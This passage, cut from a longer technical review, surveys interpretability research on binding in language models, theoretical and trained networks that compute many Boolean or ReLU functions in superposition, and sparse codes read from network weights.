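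When a text gives several attributes for each entity, a model needs a second index, for the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that gave, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In the middle layers of two models, a few directions encoded which entity and which relation an attribute belonged to. Plotting the attributes along two of these directions produced a grid. Shifting the relation index by one step made the original answer less likely and the expected new one more likely. Disturbing the same directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

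The grid is evidence against binding by multiplication, at least in these directions. Multiplying random codewords would make "Sean's birthplace" look unrelated to both "Sean's home" and "Jose's birthplace". On the grid, it shares a coordinate with each of them, as expected if the model adds an entity index and a relation index.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides the strongest causal test of binding by order. The models read four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and then a question about one of them. Zhou used other texts to calculate the average change in the last token's activation when the question moved from the first fact to the second. Adding this vector while the model processed a question about Petra should make it answer "amaranth". Zhou tested all 12 such moves on 64 new sets of words.

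| Model | Predicted answer after adding the vector | After using the activation for the other question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. Vectors calculated from a list of names without the facts succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. The model seems to count facts rather than names. When one fact had two subjects, a vector chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of cases on Qwen, while one chosen by the order of names never worked. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the success rates fell to 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.

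In Zhou's account, the activation is roughly the sum of a vector for the context and an address for the p-th fact:

h = c + aₚ + noise.

The address directs later layers to the second fact, where they find the answer, but does not itself contain "amaranth". If those layers read the fact whose address is nearest to the noisy one they receive, retrieval works like the nearest-codeword decoding of an error-correcting code. Let D be the distance from the correct address to its nearest neighbour, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each direction, and q the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds D/(2σ). With m facts, the chance of reading the right one is then between 1 − (m − 1)q and 1 − q. If D is four times σ, this is between 93% and 98% for four facts. Zhou found that addresses crowd together in the middle of a list, which would explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found position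 unreliable there.

### Which operations have causal support

| Vector-symbolic operation | Evidence in trained language models |
|---|---|
| Bundling | Causal: adding a vector for a different fact often changes the answer as predicted |
| Binding through a shared index or address | Causal, but mostly in short, artificial texts, and much stronger in some models than others |
| Binding by multiplication | Descriptive: tensor products fit well, but sums of separate features could fit the same sentences |
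| Unbinding by multiplication | None here: the Hyperdimensional Probe does this in the researchers' code |
| Clean-up against a codebook | An analogy: attention compares a query with the tokens in the text, not with a fixed list of codewords |
| Factoring | None here |

Attention reduces a model's need to unbind, because the model can look up the token "peso" itself instead of recovering it from a single bundle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds signals for order and word identity in the queries and keys that attention compares.

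This division also limits what ordinary probes can reveal. The token for "Freya" comes before "amaranth", so its activation can't contain that word, but it can hold an address that a later token links to "amaranth". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that an entity's token plays no part in retrieval just because a probe can't find the value there.

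Most of these interventions could miss binding that takes a different form. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) notes that its method estimates directions from average differences, which could understate a non-linear mechanism. A direct test of tensor-product binding would construct the activation for a word-role combination left out of the fit, insert it into the model and check whether the model's answer reflects that combination.

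## Networks designed to compute in superposition

Storing and binding features preserves information that a network already has. To use it, the network has to compute new features from combinations of existing ones, such as "this text is French and mentions a musician". There are far more combinations than features, since a thousand features form about 500,000 pairs. In 2024, two groups of theorists worked out how a small number of neurons can compute so many functions by having each neuron take part in many computations at once.

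### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

The AND of two on-off features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it exactly as ReLU(a + b − 1), but giving every pair its own neuron takes about n²/2 neurons for n features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a way for pairs to share neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. A linear readout computes the AND of a and b by averaging the neurons that connect to both.

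If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1, then each input reaches about 1,000 neurons, two inputs share about 100, and three share about 10. The table shows how other active inputs, c and e, affect the readout for a and b.

| Active inputs | Output of the 100 neurons that a and b share | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | all give 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 90 give 1, 10 give 2 | 1.1 |
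| a | all give 0 | 0 |
| a and c | 10 give 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 |
| c and e | 1 gives 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 |

If a is active and b is not, each unrelated active input adds about 0.1 to a readout that should be 0. If neither is active, an error occurs only when two unrelated active inputs feed into the same neuron, which is rarer.

These errors only push the readout up, so it never falls below 1 when both inputs are active. A threshold of 0.9 therefore catches every pair of active inputs and leaves much more room for interference than a threshold of 0.5. With 400,000 inputs and at most three active, a standard tail bound shows that one random draw of the connections has over a 99% chance of reading every pair correctly for every possible active set. This means 80 billion ANDs can be read from 10,000 neurons.

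The required layer width grows roughly as the square of the number of active inputs. With ten active inputs, the readout for a pair with only one active member would be about 0.9. Lowering the connection probability to 0.02 reduces this to 0.18, but each pair then shares only four neurons unless the layer grows to 250,000 neurons.

The same idea works for other functions. With a bias of −2, neurons compute ANDs of three inputs, but three inputs share only 10 neurons in the example. Sums and differences of ANDs give any Boolean function of a few inputs.

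### What log to the eighth power means at a million features

For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order log⁸n/ε² is enough to keep every readout within ε of the correct value. This width grows very slowly with n, but it is already enormous for a million features. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸n, with logarithms to base 2, is then about 25 billion. With ε = 0.5 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives 100 billion neurons, a fifth of the number needed for one neuron per pair of features. The proof also sets the connection probability to log²n/√d, which would be above 1 for a million features and 10,000 neurons.

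The eighth power comes from the proof, not the design. The proof's separate error terms would already allow log⁴n. The calculation behind the 80 billion ANDs keeps the connection probability fixed, and the required width grows only in proportion to log n. In this case, the published formula is far too pessimistic at realistic sizes.

*The Ball and the Box* gives more precise widths for an easier problem, in which each AND has its own threshold neuron and all the neurons read from one random code. This compresses the stored vector, but the ANDs don't share neurons. For a million features with 100 active, its first-order formulas give between 21,000 and 29,000 dimensions. The lower figure uses the best threshold and requires only that all outputs are probably correct. The higher figure uses a threshold halfway between one and two active inputs and requires the expected number of errors to approach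 zero. The second requirement is stricter because one badly read feature can spoil every pair that includes it, so a rare bad case can produce many errors.

### Why errors grow with depth

In the 10,000-neuron example, each input reached the layer without interference. Inside a deep network, the inputs would themselves be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues replace each input with its linear readout, so a neuron adds up the readouts of all the features it connects to, including their interference. With a million features and a connection probability of 0.1, each neuron would add up about 100,000 readouts. If three features are active in 10,000 dimensions, each readout is typically off by 0.017 and the sum by about 5.5, far more than the signal of 1.

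Sparser connections in a wider layer reduce this noise. By the same calculation, the width then has to grow as n^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same rate, but its theorem gives √n.

Even without interference, errors build up from layer to layer. If a and b are both 1.01 instead of 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 1.02. The error can double with every AND, so an initial error of 0.01 can exceed one half after six layers. An earlier proposal for compressing many small networks into one had a similar problem. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the proposal's error calculations for several layers were wrong, and the errors grew too large until a change to the construction fixed this.

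Hänni and colleagues require every readout in their construction to be close to 0 or 1, because it is not enough for a readout to put active and inactive cases on the correct sides of a threshold. Their counterexample has two activations, x and y, that can take any value between −1 and 1. Feature a is active when x is positive, and feature b when y is positive. A threshold at zero separates the cases perfectly, but a ReLU layer's output barely changes between x = 0.0001 and x = −0.0001, even though feature a is active only in the first case. No single layer can make "a and b" linearly separable for all such inputs.

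### A layer that rounds errors away

To stop errors from building up, Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each AND layer. It gives every feature a new random codeword, in which about √(d/k) neurons have the value +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The layer works in three steps:

1. Read every feature from the incoming activation vector with its linear readout.
2. Multiply each feature's codeword by its reading, and add up the results.
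3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

If the readings were perfect, every total would be a whole number, because each active feature adds 1 or −1 to its neurons. As long as the combined error in a neuron is below one third, rounding removes it completely. The function 3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)] does this for totals near 0 and 1. It stays at 0 until x reaches one third, then rises to 1 at two thirds and stays there. Eight ReLUs make the full staircase from −2 to 2. Rounding the totals is similar to decoding a received string to the nearest codeword, except that the layer rounds each neuron separately.

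Some error remains. If three or more active features share a neuron, their total can lie outside the staircase. The new codewords also overlap, so readouts from the corrected vector have interference of about √(k/d). The correction layer brings errors back down to this level at each step, which stops them from growing.

Correction works only in very wide layers. With d = 10,000 and k = 4, each codeword uses 50 neurons and typical interference is 0.02. Suppose an AND layer doubles this error to 0.04. With only 10,000 features, each neuron in the correction layer still adds up about 50 readings, so its total is typically off by about 0.28. Rounding then leaves some error in about a quarter of neurons, so the new readouts are no more accurate than the old ones. With a million dimensions and two million features, the same doubling raises the error from 0.002 to 0.004, and the totals are off by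 only about 0.13. Rounding then fails in less than 1% of neurons, and the error falls back to about 0.002. But at eight ReLUs per staircase, this layer would need eight million ReLUs to handle two million features, so the savings appear only at even larger sizes.

Hänni and colleagues state that a network alternating AND layers with correction layers can compute a sparse Boolean circuit with n features per layer, using about n^(2/3)k² neurons per layer, ignoring powers of log n. The circuit can have any depth polynomial in n. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less certain than the single-layer result.

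*Rotations in Superposition* tested the related framework for compressing many circuits, using a network with hand-set weights. A comment below the post reports that the updated framework works in some conditions, but that under those conditions, networks small enough for a laptop have little room for superposition. Researchers have also slightly disturbed the activations of language models to test a separate question, whether trained networks correct errors at all.

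### Counting tasks to bound the number of parameters

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how small a network can be if it must be able to perform any task from a large family, depending on how its parameters are set. Each task in their main family is an ordered list of m ANDs. For example, output 1 might be "a and b" and output 2 "c and e".

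A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of bits in the parameters. For m fixed pairs, the ANDs can appear in the output in m! orders, and each order is a different task. If Alice wants to tell Bob one of these orders, and both know the network's architecture, she can send him parameters that make the network compute the ANDs in that order. Bob can then recover the full order by running the network on m test inputs, each with exactly one of the pairs active, and seeing which output switches on. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m!) bits for almost all orders, since otherwise Alice could send messages in fewer bits than information theory allows.

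For a million ANDs, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. A network with two layers of d × d weights, at eight bits per weight, has 16d² bits, so it needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer. For a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, d must be at least of order √(m log m). A network of width d can therefore compute at most on the order of d²/log d features chosen in this way.

Adler and Shavit use an error-correcting code to extend the bound to networks that make mistakes. Suppose the network may be wrong on up to 10% of the test inputs. Alice uses only orders that differ from each other on more than 20% of those inputs. Each order is a codeword with one symbol per test input, so Bob can recover Alice's order by picking the codeword nearest to what he observes. Enough orders remain that a network computing a million ANDs still needs about 14.5 million bits.

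Much of this requirement comes from specifying where each result goes. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of the same size for moving m features into a chosen order, a task that involves no logic. The bound is lower if the order of the ANDs doesn't matter. Choosing a million ANDs from the 50 million pairs of 10,000 inputs then requires at least 5.6 million bits if the network makes no errors.

### A construction close to the bound

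Adler and Shavit also design networks that compute any such list with about √m log m neurons, within a factor of √(log m) of the lower bound. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The simplest version gives each output a small random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network reads the inputs and sends both members of each pair to that pair's channel. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel switch on only if both inputs are active. The network then averages over each channel, writes the results into a new random code and rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

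Describing these steps requires matrices with a row or column for every feature, but the finished network contains only their d × d products. Because the rounding is exact, such networks can be chained to any depth without accumulating error.

Output channels become crowded when one input feeds many outputs. For inputs that appear in more than m^(1/4) outputs, or about 32 when m is a million, Adler and Shavit instead use input channels, which give each input its own random set of neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do. Two inputs are then combined in the neurons their sets share. Pairs with one heavily used input and one lightly used input need a mixture of the two methods. Inputs that appear in more than √m outputs can cause too much noise, so when two of them are active, an extra neuron switches off part of the network and a different part computes their AND.

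The basic design allows only two active inputs. For k active inputs, the width grows by a further factor of about k2^k log n. With ten active inputs, k2^k is 10,240, and with 100 the design is unusable. This exponential growth comes from the construction, and the lower bound doesn't show that it is necessary. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found output channels in small trained networks, which suggests that at least part of the design is realistic.

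### Storing features, computing them and two different questions

The table compares the widths needed to store and to compute a million features, assuming that only a few are active at once. Logarithms are base 2, and unknown constants are set to 1.

| Task | Formula | Width for m = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Store which of m features are active | log m | 20 |
| Compute any ordered list of m ANDs, lower bound | √(m log m) | 4,500 |
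| Compute any ordered list of m ANDs, construction | √m log m | 20,000 |

The true constant for storage is larger. Vompa's formula gives 306 dimensions for two active features. Still, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of specified features it can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width. For a width d of 4,096, d²/log d is about 1.4 million. Hänni and colleagues also estimate that a network can compute with roughly d² features, and suggest that SAE dictionaries should grow with the square of a layer's width. Shi and colleagues point out that this estimate is informal and has no proof.

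Adler and Shavit's limit applies to one architecture that can perform any task in a huge family, depending on its parameters. The network of Hänni and colleagues performs a single task, "compute every pair", so its parameters don't have to specify a choice, and the counting argument requires log₂(1) = 0 bits. The 10,000 neurons in the example above could therefore make 80 billion ANDs readable without contradicting the limit, although d²/log d at that width is only 7.5 million. Shi and colleagues note that whether a design is exact or approximate doesn't explain the difference, since any readout with an error below one half becomes exact after thresholding.

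Adler and Shavit attribute the difference to the original all-pairs design not having its inputs and outputs in superposition, which is also part of the answer. The 80 billion readouts have about 100 nonzero weights each, none of which count towards the 10,000 neurons. In a real network, the next layer would have to compute the readouts. If it also has d neurons, its d² weights can pick out only about d²/log d particular ANDs, even if the current layer makes many more readable.

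### Random networks already make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias also makes every pairwise AND readable. A four-neuron version with weights of 1 or −1 on the inputs a and b shows how this works.

| Weights on a and b | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
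| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same-sign neurons minus opposite-sign neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing the last row by two gives exactly the AND of a and b. In a large random layer, the readout again adds the neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracts the others. If b is inactive, its weights have no effect, so the added and subtracted groups cancel on average. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the added group has the larger total. Other active features contribute noise that averages out over many neurons. With 10,000 neurons and two active inputs, the typical error is about 0.04.

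The readout has to be scaled to the number of active features. If it gives 1 for an active pair when nothing else is active, it gives only about a third when ten features are active. For inputs in superposition, Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that all activation vectors have nearly the same length, or add layers that make the lengths equal.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reports the effect in a small network whose first layer was frozen at random values, with only the readout trained. The readout weights formed a pattern similar to the one in a fully trained network. Training the first layer as well reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

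This explains the earlier warning that a probe can find functions the network never uses. A layer may make "this text is French and mentions a musician" readable simply because its neurons mix their inputs and apply a ReLU. Hänni and colleagues extend the warning to SAEs, which may also find features that play no part in later computation. A useful control is to train the same probe on a layer with random weights that receives the same inputs. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the trained layer is not evidence that training produced the function.

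The theorem uses readouts calculated from the network's weights, and Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a limited number of examples will succeed. Such a probe may have thousands of weights to learn, and there may be few texts in which two particular rare features occur together.

Random mixing could also explain why linear probes can read the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models, as Marks found. The XOR of a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is active. It equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a probe can read it whenever it can read a, b and (a AND b). If b is inactive in all the training examples, an ordinary probe for a can fit them equally well by reading the XOR, but the XOR gives the opposite answer when b is active. Newgas suggests that probes often avoid this mistake because the usual penalties on large weights favour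 reading a. In the trained network, reading the XOR took about twice as much total weight as reading a.

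## A trained network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit, proved by designing networks that a few neurons can compute many functions, but not that training finds such solutions. Three papers, all with Stefan Heimersheim as an author, studied this on one small task, in which 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. A network trained in 2025 seemed to succeed, but its advantage came from an unintended flaw in the set-up. A 2026 version without that flaw, trained with a different loss, does appear to share its neurons among all 100 functions.

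### A network that beat its baseline

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) used this network to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts, one for each computation. The network received 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. The inputs were encoded as a single vector in a 1,000-dimensional space, with a fixed random direction for each input. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons took this vector as input, and a skip connection added the original vector to the layer's output. The same 100 directions then served as linear readouts. Since the skip connection already supplied x, the neurons seemed to need to supply only ReLU(x).

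A simple solution without sharing gives 50 inputs one neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because it is negative half the time and the average square of the positive values is 1/3. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs similarly.

Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but their experiments did not settle whether it did.

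### How the skip connection changed the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the skip connection also mixed the inputs. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the readout for one input picks up a little of every other active input. The neurons had to cancel this interference as well as compute the ReLUs. Training them is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

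y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M holds the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The extra term makes a low loss easier to reach. Suppose only one input is active at a time, with value 1. The correct outputs for the 100 cases form a 100 × 100 matrix, I + M, where I is the identity matrix. Fifty neurons can only produce a matrix of rank 50, which captures 50 independent directions. Without M, all 100 directions are equally strong, so the network loses half of the total whichever 50 it keeps. Adding M makes some directions stronger and others weaker, and the network can keep the strong ones. For a random symmetric M with entries of typical size 0.03, and neurons that stay off for negative inputs, this reasoning gives a loss of about 0.063, close to what the trained network achieved.

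The experiments of Bhagat and colleagues support this explanation:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- As the entries of M grew from zero, the loss fell until their typical size was about 0.03, and then rose again.
- The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of I + M.
- A network trained with mixing went straight back to the baseline loss when training continued without it. Mixing therefore did more than help training find a good solution to the original task.

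Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that width, where the mixing also happened to be near its most helpful size.

Bhagat and colleagues also explained the puzzle about sparsity. The original tests evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Networks trained with each input active at most about 5% of the time spread their neurons over all the inputs, and did worse when the inputs became dense. Networks trained with each input active at least about 20% of the time mostly used one neuron for each of half the inputs.

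Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The baseline of 0.083 also assumes no mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out the adjusted value. They built weights from M alone that beat this baseline, but by less than the trained network did. So the details of the mechanism remain unclear, although the loss of the advantage at M = 0 is strong evidence about its source.

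### Why the exponent of the loss matters

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the skip connection, so the target was ReLU(x). The network has an encoder matrix, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and a decoder matrix. Each of the 100 inputs is active 2% of the time, so two are active on average. The network again learned half the functions and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

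A calculation for one active input shows why the loss makes such a difference. Let g be the output for an input that is active at 1, so the error on that output is 1 − g. Some of the signal also leaks into the other 99 outputs. A bound in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* implies that, with twice as many features as neurons, the squares of these leaks add up to at least g² on average. If the network treats all inputs alike, its total squared error is therefore at least

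(1 − g)² + g²,

which is never below one half. Dedicated neurons also average one half, with no error for 50 inputs and an error of 1 for the rest. Squared error therefore gives sharing no advantage when one input is active.

A higher exponent penalizes many small errors much less than one large error. If the leaks are all equal, each is about g/10, and their fourth powers add up to only g⁴/99. The table shows the lowest possible average error under this assumption.

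| Exponent | Dedicated neurons | Best shared code | Output g of the shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

The trained networks follow the same pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all led to sharing. They divided the standard deviation of the error across inputs by its mean, which gives about 1 if half the inputs have no error and the rest have equal errors. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and 0.028 to 0.046 for the higher exponents, with almost no variation across ten training runs.

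With the fourth-power loss, the network's output for a single active input is about 0.81 times the correct value, close to the 0.82 in the table. Undershooting is worthwhile because it also reduces the leaks. But the calculation overstates the shared code's advantage. It gives dedicated neurons about 90 times the loss of a shared code, while the measured ratio was 28. Real leaks are unequal, and the network often has several active inputs at once.

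The tie at exponent 2 doesn't explain why training on squared error produced dedicated neurons. The reason is probably that some inputs have several active features. In a shared neuron, a negative value on one feature can cancel part of another's signal, whereas dedicated neurons don't interact.

Some networks can learn to share dimensions under squared error. The storage model of Elhage and colleagues did, but only with a ReLU after the decoder to remove small leaks. The network here has nothing after its linear decoder to remove them.

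### The sparse code that training found

The encoder weights of the network trained on the fourth-power loss fall into two clearly separate groups. Each input has a weight of about 0.34 to a few neurons and about −0.02 to all the others. The neurons with large weights form the input's codeword. Codewords contain five to seven neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

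If one input is active at 1, each neuron in its codeword outputs about 0.34. The remaining neurons receive a slightly negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the input is −1, the codeword's neurons stay off, as the task requires, and the other neurons output only about 0.02 each.

The decoder is almost exactly a scaled version of the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder (their cosine similarity is 0.996). Because the codewords overlap little, the decoder reads each input from roughly the same neurons that encode it. Replacing the trained decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim imposed this form from the start of training, so that the encoder could adapt to it, the loss was only 5% higher than without the restriction.

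They also tested whether the positions of the active neurons identify the input. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, they took the neuron outputs produced by one input and placed them on the other's codeword. The decoder's largest output always switched to the second input, which confirms that it depends on the positions rather than the small differences in strength. The test is not demanding, because a decoder that reads each input from its own codeword would be expected to pass it. It also used only one active input at a time, so it did not examine how the network separates overlapping codewords.

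### Three numbers and a list of codewords

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one encoder weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and the scale of the pseudoinverse decoder. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Because the loss raises errors to the fourth power, the errors are only about 3% larger. The description still includes the full list of codewords, a table of 5,000 on-off entries, compared with 10,000 weights in the original network.

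To test whether those particular codewords mattered, they replaced them with designed ones. Two random codewords with 5.5 of the 50 neurons each share 5.5 × 5.5/50, or about 0.6 neurons, on average, but the overlap varies a lot between pairs. With five neurons each, 58% of random pairs share none, 35% share one, 7% share two and about 0.5% share three or more.

A fourth-power loss penalizes the rare large overlaps heavily. If the leak between two inputs is proportional to the number of neurons they share, a pair sharing two neurons adds 16 times as much to the loss as a pair sharing one. By this measure, pairs that share one neuron contribute only about a fifth of the total, even though they are far more common than pairs that share more.

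Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced the large overlaps by repeatedly swapping a neuron in one codeword with a neuron in another, keeping each swap if the sum of squared overlaps did not rise. They did this for random codes and for balanced codes, in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The table compares the results for codewords of five neurons. The last column is the fourth root of the loss ratio.

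| Network | Loss relative to the trained network | Relative size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Balanced code | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| Random code, overlaps reduced | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Balanced code, overlaps reduced | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Trained network's own codewords, three numbers | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Dedicated neurons for half the inputs | 28 | 2.3 |

The exchanges don't change how many codewords each neuron belongs to, which helps explain why balanced codes do better. In a random code with an average of 10 codewords per neuron, the number typically varies by about three either way, and exchanges can't correct this imbalance. In a balanced code, every neuron belongs to exactly 10 codewords. The overlaps between the 4,950 pairs of codewords then always total 2,250, so exchanges can only spread them more evenly, ideally until no pair shares more than one neuron.

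These results suggest that the evenness of the list of codewords matters, but that the particular codewords on it hardly do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe their network as an apparent empirical example of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The trained code does resemble those codes, but it is clearly more regular than a random one, and its task uses continuous values instead of on-off features.

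### A similar code under a different loss

The small network in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, which Gibson trained at about the same time, also learned a sparse set of neurons for each input. It had to give its input tokens equal probability regardless of their strengths, so it needed to detect which tokens were active but not to output their values.

In the network that computes ReLUs, two active inputs that share a neuron distort each other's values, but in Gibson's network, overlap between active tokens can help. It leaves fewer neurons switched on in total, so they are less likely to cover the whole codeword of an absent token. When the active neurons covered all but one neuron of an absent token's codeword, that token received some probability, but less than a token whose codeword was fully covered.

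Gibson's result also shows that a sparse code doesn't require a fourth-power loss. The network was trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For fixed targets, this is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models. In this respect, Gibson's task is closer to language model training than the ReLU task is.

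### What remains unexplained

The large encoder weights are unequal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a balanced code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. With the trained network's codewords, fitting individual encoder weights lowered the loss ratio from 1.13 to 1.05, and training the decoder freely lowered it to 1.06. Only the network with both its trained encoder and its trained decoder reached 1. These remaining gaps are about 3% or less in error size, so the main mechanism seems well understood. Gibson's network also has features that aren't fully explained, including unequal weights and outputs that are more uniform than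 the explanation predicts.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute absolute values in superposition in 2022, and Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim overlook these earlier networks when they write that, until very recently, there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training. Their own work stands out mainly for how fully it explains the network's weights.

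The task is far simpler than anything a language model does. Each input is a known feature on its own axis, the features are independent, and the correct function is the same for all of them, so researchers can read the codewords directly from the encoder. In a language model, they would first have to find the feature directions and then check whether the weights from each direction to the neurons fall into two groups.

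Two functions per neuron is also modest sharing compared with what the designed networks achieve. In a larger version with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, errors were still spread evenly across the inputs, with a variation of 0.06. Compressing the original 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before they reached the neurons raised the variation to 0.20, which is weaker evidence of sharing. Neither check covered the codewords themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also leave open whether deeper networks would learn similar codes, and whether they would develop anything like Hänni and colleagues' correction layers, which stop leaks from building up between layers.

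## Codes in networks trained on Boolean logic

The 50-neuron network in the previous section applied the same function to each input separately. To compute a logical formula such as "a and b", a network must combine its inputs. Researchers have trained small networks on several such tasks and compared the results with the codes that theory suggests. The networks learned overlapping codes on one task, a dense circuit on another, and a mixture of shared neurons and a method that needs no superposition on a third.

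### Two clauses that share a neuron

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call their explanation "feature channel coding". A clause is a group of inputs joined by AND, and its code is a set of neurons. Each neuron in the set has a positive weight on every input of the clause and computes the whole clause by itself. The output channels in Adler and Shavit's designed networks work the same way.

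Suppose the code for "a and b" is neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the code for "c and e" is neurons 3, 4 and 5. Every neuron has a bias of −1.

| Neuron | Inputs with weight 1 (others 0) | Output if a and b are active | Output if a and c are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | a, b, c, e | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | c, e | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | c, e | 0 | 0 |

When a and c are active, neither clause is true, but neuron 3 still switches on because it does so whenever any two of its inputs are active. If each clause has its own readout that averages the three neurons in its code, this false activation produces a readout of only 1/3, which a threshold of one half removes.

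A network that only reports whether any clause is true has a harder problem, because it adds up the outputs of all the neurons. Suppose a third clause, "f and g", uses neurons 5, 6 and 1. If a, c and f are active, the three shared neurons each output 1, so the total is 3, the same as when a clause is true.

Neurons with negative output weights can correct the false total of 3. A neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) outputs 1 if a is active without b, and the network can subtract that from the total. With one such neuron for each clause, the false total falls to 0, while "a and b" still gives 3. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained networks contain both types of neuron.

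### Reading codes from the signs of weights

The training task is to compute whether a Boolean formula is true for a given input. In an example from Kodama and colleagues, the formula has four clauses, each with four of the 16 input variables, and it is true if all four variables in at least one clause are active. Every input in their data has more active variables than the four a clause needs, so the network can't succeed just by counting them.

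To find a clause's code, a researcher looks at the signs of its four weights at each neuron. A neuron with a positive output weight should have four positive signs (4P). A neuron with a negative output weight should have one positive and three negative signs (3N1P), so that it switches on when one variable of the clause is active without the others.

Some of these patterns will appear by chance. Four random signs are all positive one time in 16, and form a 3N1P pattern one time in four. In an untrained network with eight positive-output neurons, about 40% of clauses would have at least one 4P pattern. Adler and colleagues so compared trained networks with random ones, and found more 4P patterns in the trained networks.

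They also showed how to recover a formula from the weights alone, which is a harder test than counting patterns. A neuron that serves two clauses has eight positive weights, which give 70 possible groups of four variables, only two of them real clauses. Identifying those two requires the weights of other neurons, because variables in the same clause should have matching signs across the neurons that carry its code, while variables from different clauses usually won't.

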